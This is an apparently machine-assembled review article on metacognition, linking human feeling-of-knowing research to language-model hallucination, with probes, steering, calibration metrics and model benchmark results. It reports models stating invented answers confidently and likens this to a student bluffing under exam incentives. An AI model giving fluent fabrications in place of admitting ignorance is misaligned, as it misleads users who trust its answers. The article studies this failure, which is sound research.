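# Metacognitive Monitoring and Fluent Fabrication in Trained Language Models

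## Knowing, knowing that one knows, and inventing an answer

Metacognition is the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking. Answering a question involves two parts of it. *Metacognitive monitoring* is judging one's own knowledge, such as whether one knows a fact. *Metacognitive control* is acting on that judgment by answering, searching memory for longer or saying "I don't know". Psychologists have studied both experimentally since the 1960s. The same abilities have become a practical concern in computing because large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can state a falsehood as smoothly as a truth.

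A question about a little-known person separates the parts. Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In May 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date falls in autumn. Such a question allows four outcomes:

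| | Gives a date | Withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the date** | A correct answer | Knowledge left unused |
| **Does not know the date** | An invented date, right about once in 365 tries | A justified "I don't know" |

The rows describe knowledge and the columns describe behaviour. Monitoring has no row or column because it should connect the two. Someone who gives a date for every name always falls in the left-hand column, whether their monitoring is excellent or absent. DeepSeek-V3's invented dates therefore have at least two possible explanations. Perhaps nothing in the model registered that the date was missing, or perhaps something did and the model produced a date anyway. The first fault calls for better self-assessment, and the second for a higher *answering threshold*, the confidence above which a person or model gives an answer instead of withholding it.

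### The object level and the meta level

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) gave psychology its standard model of how monitoring and control work together. The model divides cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or calculating, and a meta level, which holds a model of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, which updates the meta level's model. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an action at the object level. The relation is asymmetric because the object level has no model of the meta level. Two department chairmen comparing notes also exchange information, but neither acts as a meta level for the other.

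A system can have monitoring or control without the other. Control yields no information about how an action is going, so a system with only control acts without knowing whether the action is working. A system with only monitoring can observe what is happening but cannot change it.

Nelson and Narens describe retrieval from memory as a short sequence of decisions. A person who hears a question first judges, very quickly, whether a search is worthwhile. This is a *feeling of knowing*, the judgment that one knows something one has not yet recalled, and it probably lets a quiz-show contestant press the buzzer before recalling the answer. If the search turns up nothing, the person weighs the remaining feeling of knowing against the time and effort of searching further and at some point gives up, which Nelson and Narens call an omission error. If the search turns up a candidate, the person says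 it only if their confidence in it passes a threshold. Giving a wrong candidate is a commission error, as when someone asked for the capital of Australia answers Sydney.

The thresholds in this sequence can change while memory does not. Nelson and Narens cite experiments in which marijuana made people give more wrong answers without changing how often they recalled the right one. In a study on Mount Everest, high altitude reduced wrong answers, again without changing correct recall. The number of wrong answers is therefore a poor guide to both what a person knows and how well they monitor what they know.

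Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own memories as readings from an imperfect instrument, like a telescope, whose distortions should be studied along with its valid output. This approach also suits language models, because their statements of certainty are outputs that may be wrong and need to be checked against other evidence.

Applying the framework to models takes some care. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, survey the field and find no agreed definition of metacognition; many papers use the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) asks three questions about each such finding: what the model monitors, how anyone knows, and whether the result affects what happens next. The two levels need not both be inside the model. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026),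 the object level is a model's attempts at a problem, while the meta level combines the model's self-assessments with a separately learned rule, run by ordinary software outside the model, that decides whether to stop, try again or pool several attempts.

Behaviour alone often cannot show whether a model lacks monitoring or control. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) had twenty models answer questions and then choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. Five of them kept nearly every answer, right or wrong. Cacioli calls this pattern consistent with monitoring without control, but a model with no monitoring would also produce it. Researchers have to look inside the model to tell the two apart.

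### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

The function gets its content from *pre-training*, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the function predicts books, articles, computer code and forum posts well. The result is a *base model*. Predicting text well takes more than a knowledge of grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that a program that must continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 needs some grasp of multiplication.

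Developers turn this predictor into an assistant by laying the text out as a dialogue, putting the user's request in the user's part, and letting the model continue the part of a character called the Assistant. A base model can already do this passably if the text begins with some sample conversations. *Post-training* then uses examples and rewards to adjust the model's parameters further, so that the Assistant's replies come closer to the helpful, accurate and harmless ones the developers want. The model is still a predictor of tokens, so "I don't know" has no special status. It is one possible continuation, and when a question asks for a date, it competes for probability with every possible date.

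A model can produce a birthday easily without knowing the right one, because it can learn from pre-training text that a day and a month belong after "was born on" without learning which day and month. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that this text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. Spelling and date formats follow patterns, and a model that has seen millions of examples gets them right. A particular person's birthday can't be inferred from such patterns. OpenAI compares the task to labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm can work out a birthday from a photograph.

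Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn this into a theorem. Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible texts that contain an error. Now imagine a sorting task in which half the items are valid texts, drawn as the training data present them, and half are errors drawn evenly from *E*. Any language model can do the sorting: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and an error otherwise. Then

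$$\text{error rate} \;\geq\; 2 \times \text{sorting error rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it labels valid and the total that the training data give to the same texts.

Each false text that the sorter accepts holds more than 1/|*E*| of the model's probability, so if the sorter accepts many errors, the model produces many. When the sorter rejects valid texts, the model still gives the rejected region roughly as much probability as the training data do. Valid texts in that region can hold at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's probability, and the rest of the region's probability goes to errors. Each correct birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, which makes |*V*|/|*E*| small, and no sorter can do much better than chance on a birthday that the training text never gave. The minimum error rate is therefore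 high, even if every sentence in the training data was true. In a simplified setting, the same authors show that a base model should get birthdays wrong at least about as often as birthdays appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once, for example, the model should get at least about a fifth wrong.

The theorem allows a model to avoid errors by saying "I don't know" to everything, but such a model predicts text very badly, and its δ is large. Post-training can do a milder version of this by making a model abstain more often than the training text would warrant. So the theorem explains why base models invent things, but leaves open whether assistants must.

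Before a language model states a date, its probabilities may be concentrated on one date or spread thinly across the whole year. Once the program picks a date, the reader sees a specific day and month in either case. The text therefore doesn't show whether the model knew the date, though the computation behind it may preserve that difference.

### Reading and changing internal activity

A language model turns text into probabilities through a series of layers, and each layer passes the next a long list of numbers for every token. This list is called a *hidden state*, and hidden states make up most of what people mean by a model's internal activity. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) briefly defines the two main tools for studying this activity. Both use a direction *w*, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state *h*.

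A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activity. The simplest probe multiplies the hidden state *h* and a direction *w* entry by entry and adds up the products; a high total indicates that the property is present. To build one for "this question has an answer I can give", a researcher collects questions that the model gets right and questions that it gets wrong, records the hidden states, and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. *Steering* changes the activity by adding a multiple of *w* to the hidden state while the model runs. The researcher then observes the effect on the model's behaviour.

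A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. The probe lets a researcher monitor the model. Whether the model monitors itself depends on what its later layers do with the same information. Steering partly tests this. If pushing the model's activations towards "unknown" makes it abstain, later layers are responding to the push. However, the direction might simply cause refusals without recording whether the model knows the answer.

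The best direction for reading a property is usually a poor choice for changing it. The simplest direction runs from the average hidden state of one group of texts to the average of the other. A good probe tilts away from that line because it discounts the dimensions along which texts vary for unrelated reasons. The tilt improves classification but makes steering less effective. Sadeghi and Becker found this split for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models they studied. They also compared directions at an equal disturbance of the model's predictions on neutral sentences, since a large enough push in any direction changes something. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) supports this precaution by reporting that even a random direction can steer a model on several tasks if the strength of the push adapts to the context, though random directions generally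 do worse than those taken from a probe.

### What counts as a fabrication

*Fluent fabrication* is a model's confident, well-formed statement of something it has no knowledge of. "Hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's confident falsehoods, is too broad. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for, one answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave an investment fund trading in New York, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and none of the chatbots said that it did not know.

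Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, argue that it is unhelpful to group such inventions with other falsehoods, because the causes differ. A liar believes a statement is false and wants someone else to believe it. An honest mistake repeats something the speaker did learn, such as a popular misconception common in the training text, and it tends to come out the same way each time. A reasoning error is a mistake about information the speaker has in front of it. Kalai and colleagues give an example of that too, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered two or three in ten separate trials. The correct answer is one, and the model did not need to remember anything to find it.

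The hard part of the definition is "no knowledge". *HACK* (2025), a classification of model errors, separates errors made when the model lacks a fact from errors made when it has the fact, and treats the model's certainty separately. The two kinds of error look alike in the output, so researchers usually try to distinguish them by asking the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues look for arbitrary answers, which change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. They call such answers confabulations when they are wrong, a term borrowed from neurology. Sadeghi and Becker take six answers to each question and check whether any of them is correct.

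These tests can disagree. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a neighbouring one. Its wrong replies count as arbitrary, even though it could also produce the right answer, and a weak memory would produce the same pattern of replies as a random guess between two candidates. Repeating an answer doesn't prove knowledge either, since a model may invent the same answer five times in a row. Sadeghi and Becker say that their labels describe which answers a model can reach under their procedure, not what it knows.

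The definition also doesn't settle whether the model in some sense registers that it is inventing an answer. Kalai and colleagues liken the model to a student who bluffs in a written exam. The student's monitoring works, but the exam's incentives override it, whereas a patient who confabulates is unaware that the statement is false. Both comparisons fit the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave equally well, but they imply different things about what has gone wrong.

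Three questions follow. The first is what a model's sense of knowing consists of, if it has one. It might draw on the state of the stored fact, or it might be an inference from how familiar the question looks. Researchers have long worked to distinguish such possibilities in human memory. The second question is how far probes, steering and training can reveal or strengthen that sense. The third is what happens to it in post-training. Rewarding a model for being helpful might damage its monitoring, so that its confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. Or it might only lower the confidence the model needs before it answers, in which case that confidence would still be informative.

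## How people judge whether they know something

A person who cannot recall a name may still feel sure of knowing it. *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) reported the first experimental test of whether such feelings of knowing are accurate. Later psychologists asked what these feelings are based on, even though the person cannot recall the name.

### Hart's procedure

Hart's experiment has three steps. People first try to answer general-knowledge questions from memory, such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" For each question they fail, they predict whether they would recognise the answer if they saw it. They then take a multiple-choice test on those questions, with Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter as the options for the largest planet. Recognition is usually a more sensitive test of memory than recall, so the last step can reveal knowledge that the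 first step missed.

Hart ran the procedure twice, with 22 and 16 people. Both times, people could predict fairly well which answers they would recognise. Dozens of experiments followed, on children and older adults as well as students, with material ranging from nonsense syllables to the names of entertainers. Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, summarise the standard finding that these predictions are reliably better than chance but far from perfect.

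Their own data show roughly how far. Each of 32 students ranked 21 failed questions by repeatedly choosing, from three at a time, the one whose answer they were most likely to recognise. The students then took a four-option test on nine of the questions. To score the match, the researchers used a correlation called gamma:

$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Gamma is based on every pair of questions in which the student recognised one answer and missed the other. *C* is the number of pairs in which the recognised answer had the stronger feeling of knowing, and *D* is the number in which it had the weaker one. Gamma is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance. The students averaged 0.29, which corresponds to a stronger feeling of knowing for the recognised answer in about 65 pairs out of 100.

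Some of the shortfall comes from the multiple-choice test, because a student who doesn't know the answer still has one chance in four of guessing it and may also find it by ruling out the other options. So Nelson and colleagues tried a second test without wrong options. They flashed the correct answer on a screen for about three hundredths of a second, then for slightly longer each time, until the student could read it. Students needed somewhat fewer flashes for answers they had felt they knew. The relation was weak (a gamma of −0.16), but it suggests that the feeling carries some information about memory itself, not just about how people handle multiple-choice tests.

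### Direct access

Hart's explanation was that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory and works separately from the process that retrieves it. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this to a disk directory, which shows whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would be useful to people with unreliable memories because it would prevent long searches for things that were never stored. It would also explain the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which retrieval fails but the monitor still works.

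The evidence for a monitor that detects stored answers was the accuracy of people's predictions about what they would recognize, but accuracy alone can't establish that the monitor exists. If some cue usually accompanies a stored answer, a person who relies on the cue will predict recognition better than chance without detecting the answer. To separate the two possibilities, experimenters have to change the cues without changing the stored answer, or strengthen the stored answer without changing the cues.

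### The familiarity of the question

Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that people judge quickly whether they know an answer, before they search memory for it, and that this judgment depends on *cue familiarity*. This is how familiar the question or its terms seem, whether or not the answer is available.

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested this with two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, some of which came up often enough for people to learn the answers. Each time a problem appeared, people had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it, which was meant to be too short for them to retrieve the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose retrieval, or 20 seconds if they chose calculation. Correct retrievals earned by far the most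 points.

People usually chose well. But Reder and Ritter separately varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts, and people's choices were more closely related to how often they had seen the parts than to whether they knew the answer. Someone who had practised 25 + 39 became more likely to choose retrieval for 25 × 39, a problem they had never seen. Overall, people chose retrieval as often for problems with the operation switched as for the originals.

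A defender of some form of memory access could reply that 25 × 39 may quickly call up 64, the answer to the practised sum 25 + 39, and that people mistake this for a sign that they can retrieve the right answer. *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (Schunn, Reder and colleagues, 1997) tested that possibility by making some problems familiar while giving people little chance to learn the answers. On about five of every seven appearances of these problems, the screen cleared as soon as the person had chosen between retrieval and calculation. Half of all the problems also used an operation that the experimenters had invented, so nobody knew those answers beforehand.

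People chose retrieval as often for problems they rarely got to answer as for ordinary problems with the same total exposure, although they knew the answers to only about 10% of the rarely answered problems, compared with 26% of the ordinary ones. If they had been relying on an early glimpse of the answer, they should seldom have chosen retrieval for the rarely answered problems. Their choices were still very accurate across the whole session, with gammas above 0.8. People can therefore be right most of the time about whether they know an answer while relying on something other than the answer itself.

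Schunn and colleagues also addressed an obvious puzzle: why would anyone estimate whether they can retrieve an answer when they could simply try? In their model, memory is a network with separate nodes for numbers, operations, whole problems and answers. Each node has a resting strength

$$B = c \sum_i t_i^{-d}$$

where *t<sub>i</sub>* is the time since the *i*th exposure, and *c* and *d* are constants. Every exposure adds strength, which fades quickly at first and then slowly. When a problem appears, activity spreads from the numbers and the operation to the problem node, and from there to the answer. The feeling of knowing depends on activity at the problem node, one link before the answer, so it can arise before retrieval is complete. It can also go wrong, because the numbers in 25 × 39 activate the node for 25 + 39 as well.

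The same effect appears with words. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people learn word pairs and later try to recall the second word from the first. Beforehand, people rated half of the first words for pleasantness, which made those words more familiar. This raised their feeling of knowing the second word but did not change recall. Having people produce some of the second words themselves, instead of reading them, improved recall but did not affect the feeling of knowing.

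Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993) had people study two successive lists of word pairs. When the first word of a pair on the second list had already appeared on the first list, people who couldn't recall the second word felt more strongly that they knew it. Repeating the second word had no such effect. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reviews this work along with studies of people's sense that they do *not* know something. When experimenters made unanswerable questions more familiar, people took longer to say "don't know" and more often wrongly claimed to know the answer.

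Koriat and Levy-Sadot also point out that in one experiment by Metcalfe and colleagues, familiar first words led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. Familiarity may therefore have raised the feeling of knowing partly by bringing more to mind.

### How much comes to mind

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, based a different account on this second possibility. When people search for an answer, fragments and associations come to mind even if the answer doesn't. According to Koriat, people judge whether they know the answer by how much comes to mind and how easily. They can't directly tell whether those fragments are correct, so wrong ones also strengthen their feeling that they know the answer.

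Koriat argued that Hart's procedure had hidden this effect. Suppose an experimenter asks for the name of the tiny principality between France and Spain. If the person says "Andorra", the experimenter goes on to the next question. If the person says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks for a feeling-of-knowing judgment, from which the person can infer that the answer was wrong. The procedure also treats "Liechtenstein" and a blank as the same kind of failure, although they are quite different for the person, since an answer came to mind in only one case.

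Koriat therefore asked for a judgment on every trial. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second per string. After each string, they named colours for 18 seconds, then reported as many letters as they could remember. They earned a point for each correct letter but nothing for the trial if any letter was wrong, which discouraged guessing. They then rated, from 0 to 100, their chance of picking out the string from among eight, and took that test.

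| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average feeling of knowing | Correct recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

The feeling of knowing rose with the number of letters students reported, and recognition did too, though less regularly. Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters to see what the wrong letters contributed. An extra wrong letter went with a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, but with worse recognition in 15 of 19. On two trials, students reported four wrong letters and gave an average rating of 90. In both cases, they had remembered the string from the previous trial.

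The ratings were useful even though wrong letters mislead people, partly because 89% of the letters people reported were correct. The number of correct letters also varied much more from trial to trial than the number of wrong ones. The total number of letters reported correlated at 0.83 with the number of correct letters and at zero with the number of wrong letters, so someone who merely counted letters was in effect counting correct ones. Ease of recall also helped, since correct information tends to come to mind faster.

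The letter count predicted recognition about as well as the students' own ratings did, with an average gamma of 0.58 against 0.55. This counts against the direct-access account, because if the students could also detect the stored string, their ratings should have predicted recognition better than the count did. The strings were meaningless, though, and people facing a real question can also reason about the content of what they remember.

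### Familiarity first, then search

Cue familiarity and accessibility can both contribute to the feeling of knowing, at different moments. Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that the familiarity of the question produces a quick initial feeling and also determines whether the person makes a serious effort to search memory. If the question seems unfamiliar, the person hardly searches, so the number of possible answers stored in memory makes little difference. If it seems familiar, the person searches, and whatever comes to mind adds to the initial feeling.

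They tested this with sets of four questions. One set covered the composer and choreographer of *Swan Lake* and of a much less familiar ballet, *The Legend of Joseph*. People can name many more composers than choreographers, so a search for a composer should bring up more candidates. Forty students answered what they could and estimated their chance, from 25% to 100%, of picking the correct answer from four options.

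The students were more confident of choosing the right answer when the category was larger, although a longer list of candidates should logically make people less sure. Their estimates averaged 45% for the larger categories and 38% for the smaller ones, and most of that difference came from questions about familiar subjects. Familiarity itself had a larger effect, with estimates averaging 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. The question sets were not perfectly matched, because an earlier group of students had answered somewhat more of the large-category questions correctly. But this was also true for unfamiliar subjects, where category size barely affected the estimates, so the mismatch can't easily explain the pattern.

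In later experiments, the pattern appeared when people judged after a delay but not when they judged immediately, as expected if familiarity has an immediate effect and the results of a search come later.

The proposal grew out of questions that produce strong but false feelings of knowing. Koriat had asked people in Israel which US state Yale University is in. Nobody gave the right answer, Connecticut, but 42% gave some answer, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer still put their chance of recognising the right one at 45% on average. When tested, 8% of them recognised it. A second group heard the same question about the College of William and Mary, which is in Virginia. None of them gave an answer, and they correctly felt that they did not know.

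Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that the familiarity of the name "Yale" is enough to suggest to people that the answer is somewhere in memory, and that the name also prompts them to search for it. The names of some states come to mind, perhaps because they are well known or have other associations with universities, and each plausible candidate strengthens the impression that the answer is close. "William and Mary" prompts no such search, although the people asked about it presumably knew as many states. The direct-access view has difficulty explaining this difference, because few people in either group seem to have had the answer stored. If people could check their memory directly, most of them in both groups should have found that the answer was missing.

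People mostly become familiar with a subject by learning about it, and most of what comes to mind about a subject is true. A person who judges by familiarity and by how much a memory search brings to mind will therefore usually be right about what they know, which explains Hart's results. The Yale question is an unusual case in which these regularities fail. The feeling of knowing then misleads, and the person has no separate access to memory that would reveal the error.

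Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, checked this across many questions, sorting them by how often the answers people thought of were correct. When most of those answers were correct, a stronger feeling of knowing went with better recognition. When most were wrong, the feeling was either unrelated to recognition or stronger when recognition was worse. The accuracy of the feeling thus depended heavily on the choice of questions, so the same people could look like good or bad judges of their own knowledge on different quizzes.

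Some form of direct access is still possible. In one of Schwartz and Metcalfe's experiments, showing people the answer beforehand raised their feeling of knowing. But seeing an answer can also leave more fragments for a memory search to find, so inference from cues could explain the result too. The experiments do show that cues can produce a strong feeling of knowing when people lack the knowledge, and can account for much of the feeling's accuracy when they have it.

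### Illusions of competence

People also misjudge their knowledge while they are learning, when the answer is in front of them. Koriat and Bjork (2005), in *Illusions of Competence in Monitoring One's Knowledge During Study*, showed students word pairs and asked them to predict, just after each pair disappeared, whether they would later recall the second word from the first. Some pairs were strongly associated in only one direction. In word-association tests, 72% of people respond to "kittens" with "cats", but only 2% respond to "cats" with "kittens".

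When the first word of a pair strongly suggested the second, students predicted 78% recall and achieved 79%. When the second suggested the first instead, as in "cats–kittens", they predicted 76% and achieved 60%. When students see both words together, "cats" and "kittens" seem closely related in either order, so students overlook the other words that "cats" brings to mind. Those words compete with "kittens" at the test, when students see only "cats".

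Koriat and Bjork compare this to an experiment in which people tapped out the rhythm of a well-known song and guessed how often listeners would identify it. The tappers, who knew the song, guessed about 50% on average, but listeners identified it less than 3% of the time.

A later paper by Koriat and Bjork, *Illusions of competence during study can be remedied* (2006), found that experience of being tested and delaying the judgment both reduced the inflated predictions. Earlier work by Thomas Nelson and John Dunlosky suggests why delay helps. Delay made predictions much more accurate when learners saw only the first word of a pair, but not when they saw both. With the second word hidden, learners had to try to recall it, and whether they succeeded predicted their test results better than how well the two words seemed to go together.

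## How to measure self-knowledge apart from knowledge

Much of the evidence on human metamemory, including the benefit of delaying a prediction, relies on gamma. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that gamma can shift when the task becomes easier, or when people become more confident about everything without getting better at telling what they know from what they don't. Both problems are worse for language models, which differ widely in how much they know and in how readily they claim to know it.

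Fleming and Lau distinguish three things. *Metacognitive bias* is a person's general level of confidence. *Metacognitive sensitivity* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its general level. *Metacognitive efficiency* is sensitivity relative to what the person's task performance allows. Several popular scores mix these with each other or with how much the person knows.

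### A worked example

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and report, for each question, whether they know the answer. Model A gets 900 right and always reports "I know". Model B gets 500 right and reports "I know" for 350 of its right answers and 150 of its wrong ones.

The simplest score is agreement, the share of questions on which the report matches the result. Model A scores 90% because its reports match on its 900 right answers. Model B scores 70% because its reports match on 350 right answers marked "I know" and 350 wrong ones marked "I don't know". Yet Model A's reports are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, because "I know" accompanies every answer. Model B's reports do help, since 70% of the answers marked "I know" are correct, compared with 30% of the rest.

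Some measures need a number for confidence. If Model A's "I know" counts as 90%, and Model B's two reports count as 70% and 30%, the scores are as follows:

| | Model A | Model B | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Type 2 d′ | 0 | 1.05 | no upper limit |

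Only the last two rows favour Model B.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. To compute the expected calibration error, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

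A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning has a calibration error of zero but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Model A has the same problem. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, imagines the reverse, a model that is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. A user could spot all its errors from its confidence, but its calibration error is 0.16, far worse than Model A's.

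The measured error also depends on the choice of bins. From the same answers and confidence reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, calculated an error of 0.082 with bins of equal width and 0.051 with bins that held equal numbers of answers.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Unlike calibration error, it does take some account of sensitivity, as its three parts show:

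$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar c\,(1-\bar c)}_{\text{difficulty}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j\,(f_j-\bar c_j)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j\,(\bar c_j-\bar c)^2}_{\text{resolution}}$$

Here *c̄* is the overall share of right answers, *f<sub>j</sub>* is a level of confidence, *N<sub>j</sub>* is the number of answers given at that level, and *c̄<sub>j</sub>* is the share of them that are right. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between levels of confidence. For Model A the sum is 0.09 + 0 − 0, and for Model B it is 0.25 + 0 − 0.04. Resolution lowers Model B's total by only 0.04, while its difficulty term is 0.16 higher than Model A's, so Model A gets the better score for its confidence because it knows more.

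### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Psychologists call judgments about the world "type 1" and judgments about one's own answers "type 2". The type 2 hit rate is the share of right answers that come with high confidence, and the type 2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that do. Both rates are 100% for Model A, while Model B has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%.

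When confidence has many levels, the cut-off for "high" could be anywhere on the scale, so researchers calculate both rates at every possible cut-off and plot them against each other. The area under the resulting curve, called the type 2 ROC (receiver operating characteristic), is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative. In theory, a general rise in confidence leaves the area unchanged because the calculation covers all cut-offs. But Fleming and Lau explain that the same person tends to have a larger area on an easy task than on a hard one.

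Type 2 d′ ("d-prime") needs only one cut-off:

$$d'_{\text{type 2}} = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. It gives 0.52 for 70% and −0.52 for 30%, and their difference is Model B's 1.05.

The formula gives no number for Model A, because *z* of 100% is infinite. The zero in the table means only that the two rates are equal. A common remedy is to add half a count to every cell of the table of results, but this would give Model A a d′ of about 0.7 purely because it has nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. A respectable d′ from a model that almost always claims to know is therefore worth checking, as it may come from the correction.

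Type 2 d′ also assumes that confidence in right answers and in wrong answers follows bell curves of equal width. Fleming and Lau point out that if this assumption holds for the evidence behind the answers, it can't hold for the confidence in them. Simulations they cite show that type 2 d′ then changes with general confidence, which it was supposed to exclude. Cacioli found width ratios between 0.78 and 1.18 in four small language models, so the assumption is only roughly true of them as well.

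### The same trap in real models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) tested several models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with short answers, before training the smaller ones to judge their own knowledge better. They put each question to a model in two separate conversations, asking for the answer in one and only whether the model knew it in the other, so the model could not base its "Yes" or "No" on an answer it had just given.

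| Model, without the added training | Right answers | "Yes, I know" | Agreement | Type 2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.19% | 82.20% | 81.87% | 0.95 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.24% | 92.59% | 84.66% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.68% | 96.34% | 90.71% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.43% | 36.20% | 61.65% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 35.67% | 18.22% | 62.70% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 42.86% | 53.81% | 53.30% | 0.20 |
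| Llama3.2 3B | 53.74% | 14.60% | 49.57% | 0.20 |
| Gemma3 4B | 46.53% | 19.12% | 52.75% | 0.04 |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash has the highest agreement, but its d′ is the lowest of the three large commercial models and close to that of Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that gets only half the questions right. The percentages Park and colleagues report imply that Gemini claimed to know about 97% of the answers it got right and about 88% of those it got wrong. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures are about 84% and 53%. All three commercial models would have had higher agreement if they had replied "Yes" to everything, because their agreement would then have equalled their share of right answers.

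Claude had a higher d′, but its reports were not accurate in every respect. When it replied "No", it knew the answer 82% of the time. Its replies carried more information than Gemini's, but its threshold for saying "Yes" was so high that it replied "No" to many questions it could answer. Because d′ is not wholly independent of where a model sets this threshold, the gap between 0.95 and 0.68 is suggestive, and the gap between 0.95 and 0.94 is meaningless.

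A "Yes" or "No" also hides how close the decision was. Park and colleagues therefore calculated a graded confidence from the probabilities that a model gave to the two words:

$$D = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Measured this way, the untrained Qwen models all had ROC areas above 0.5, and Qwen2.5 3B reached 0.601. Their probabilities contained a little information about what they knew, even though their replies alone looked almost uninformative.

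### Allowing for how much a model knows

Someone who guesses at random on a two-choice test will get about half the answers right by luck, and can't tell which ones, however good their self-insight. Poor performance therefore limits metacognitive sensitivity. Meta-d′ is meant to correct for this.

It applies to tasks in which a person decides between two possibilities, such as whether a faint signal was present, and then rates their confidence. The ordinary, type 1 d′ measures how well the decisions distinguish the two. Meta-d′ is the type 1 d′ that an ideal judge would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the person actually gave. Since both are in the same units, they can be divided:

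$$M\text{-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If a person's decisions give a d′ of 2 and their confidence ratings give a meta-d′ of 1.4, the M-ratio is 1.4/2, or 0.7. This means the confidence ratings reflect 70% of the evidence behind the decisions. A ratio of 1 means they reflect all of it.

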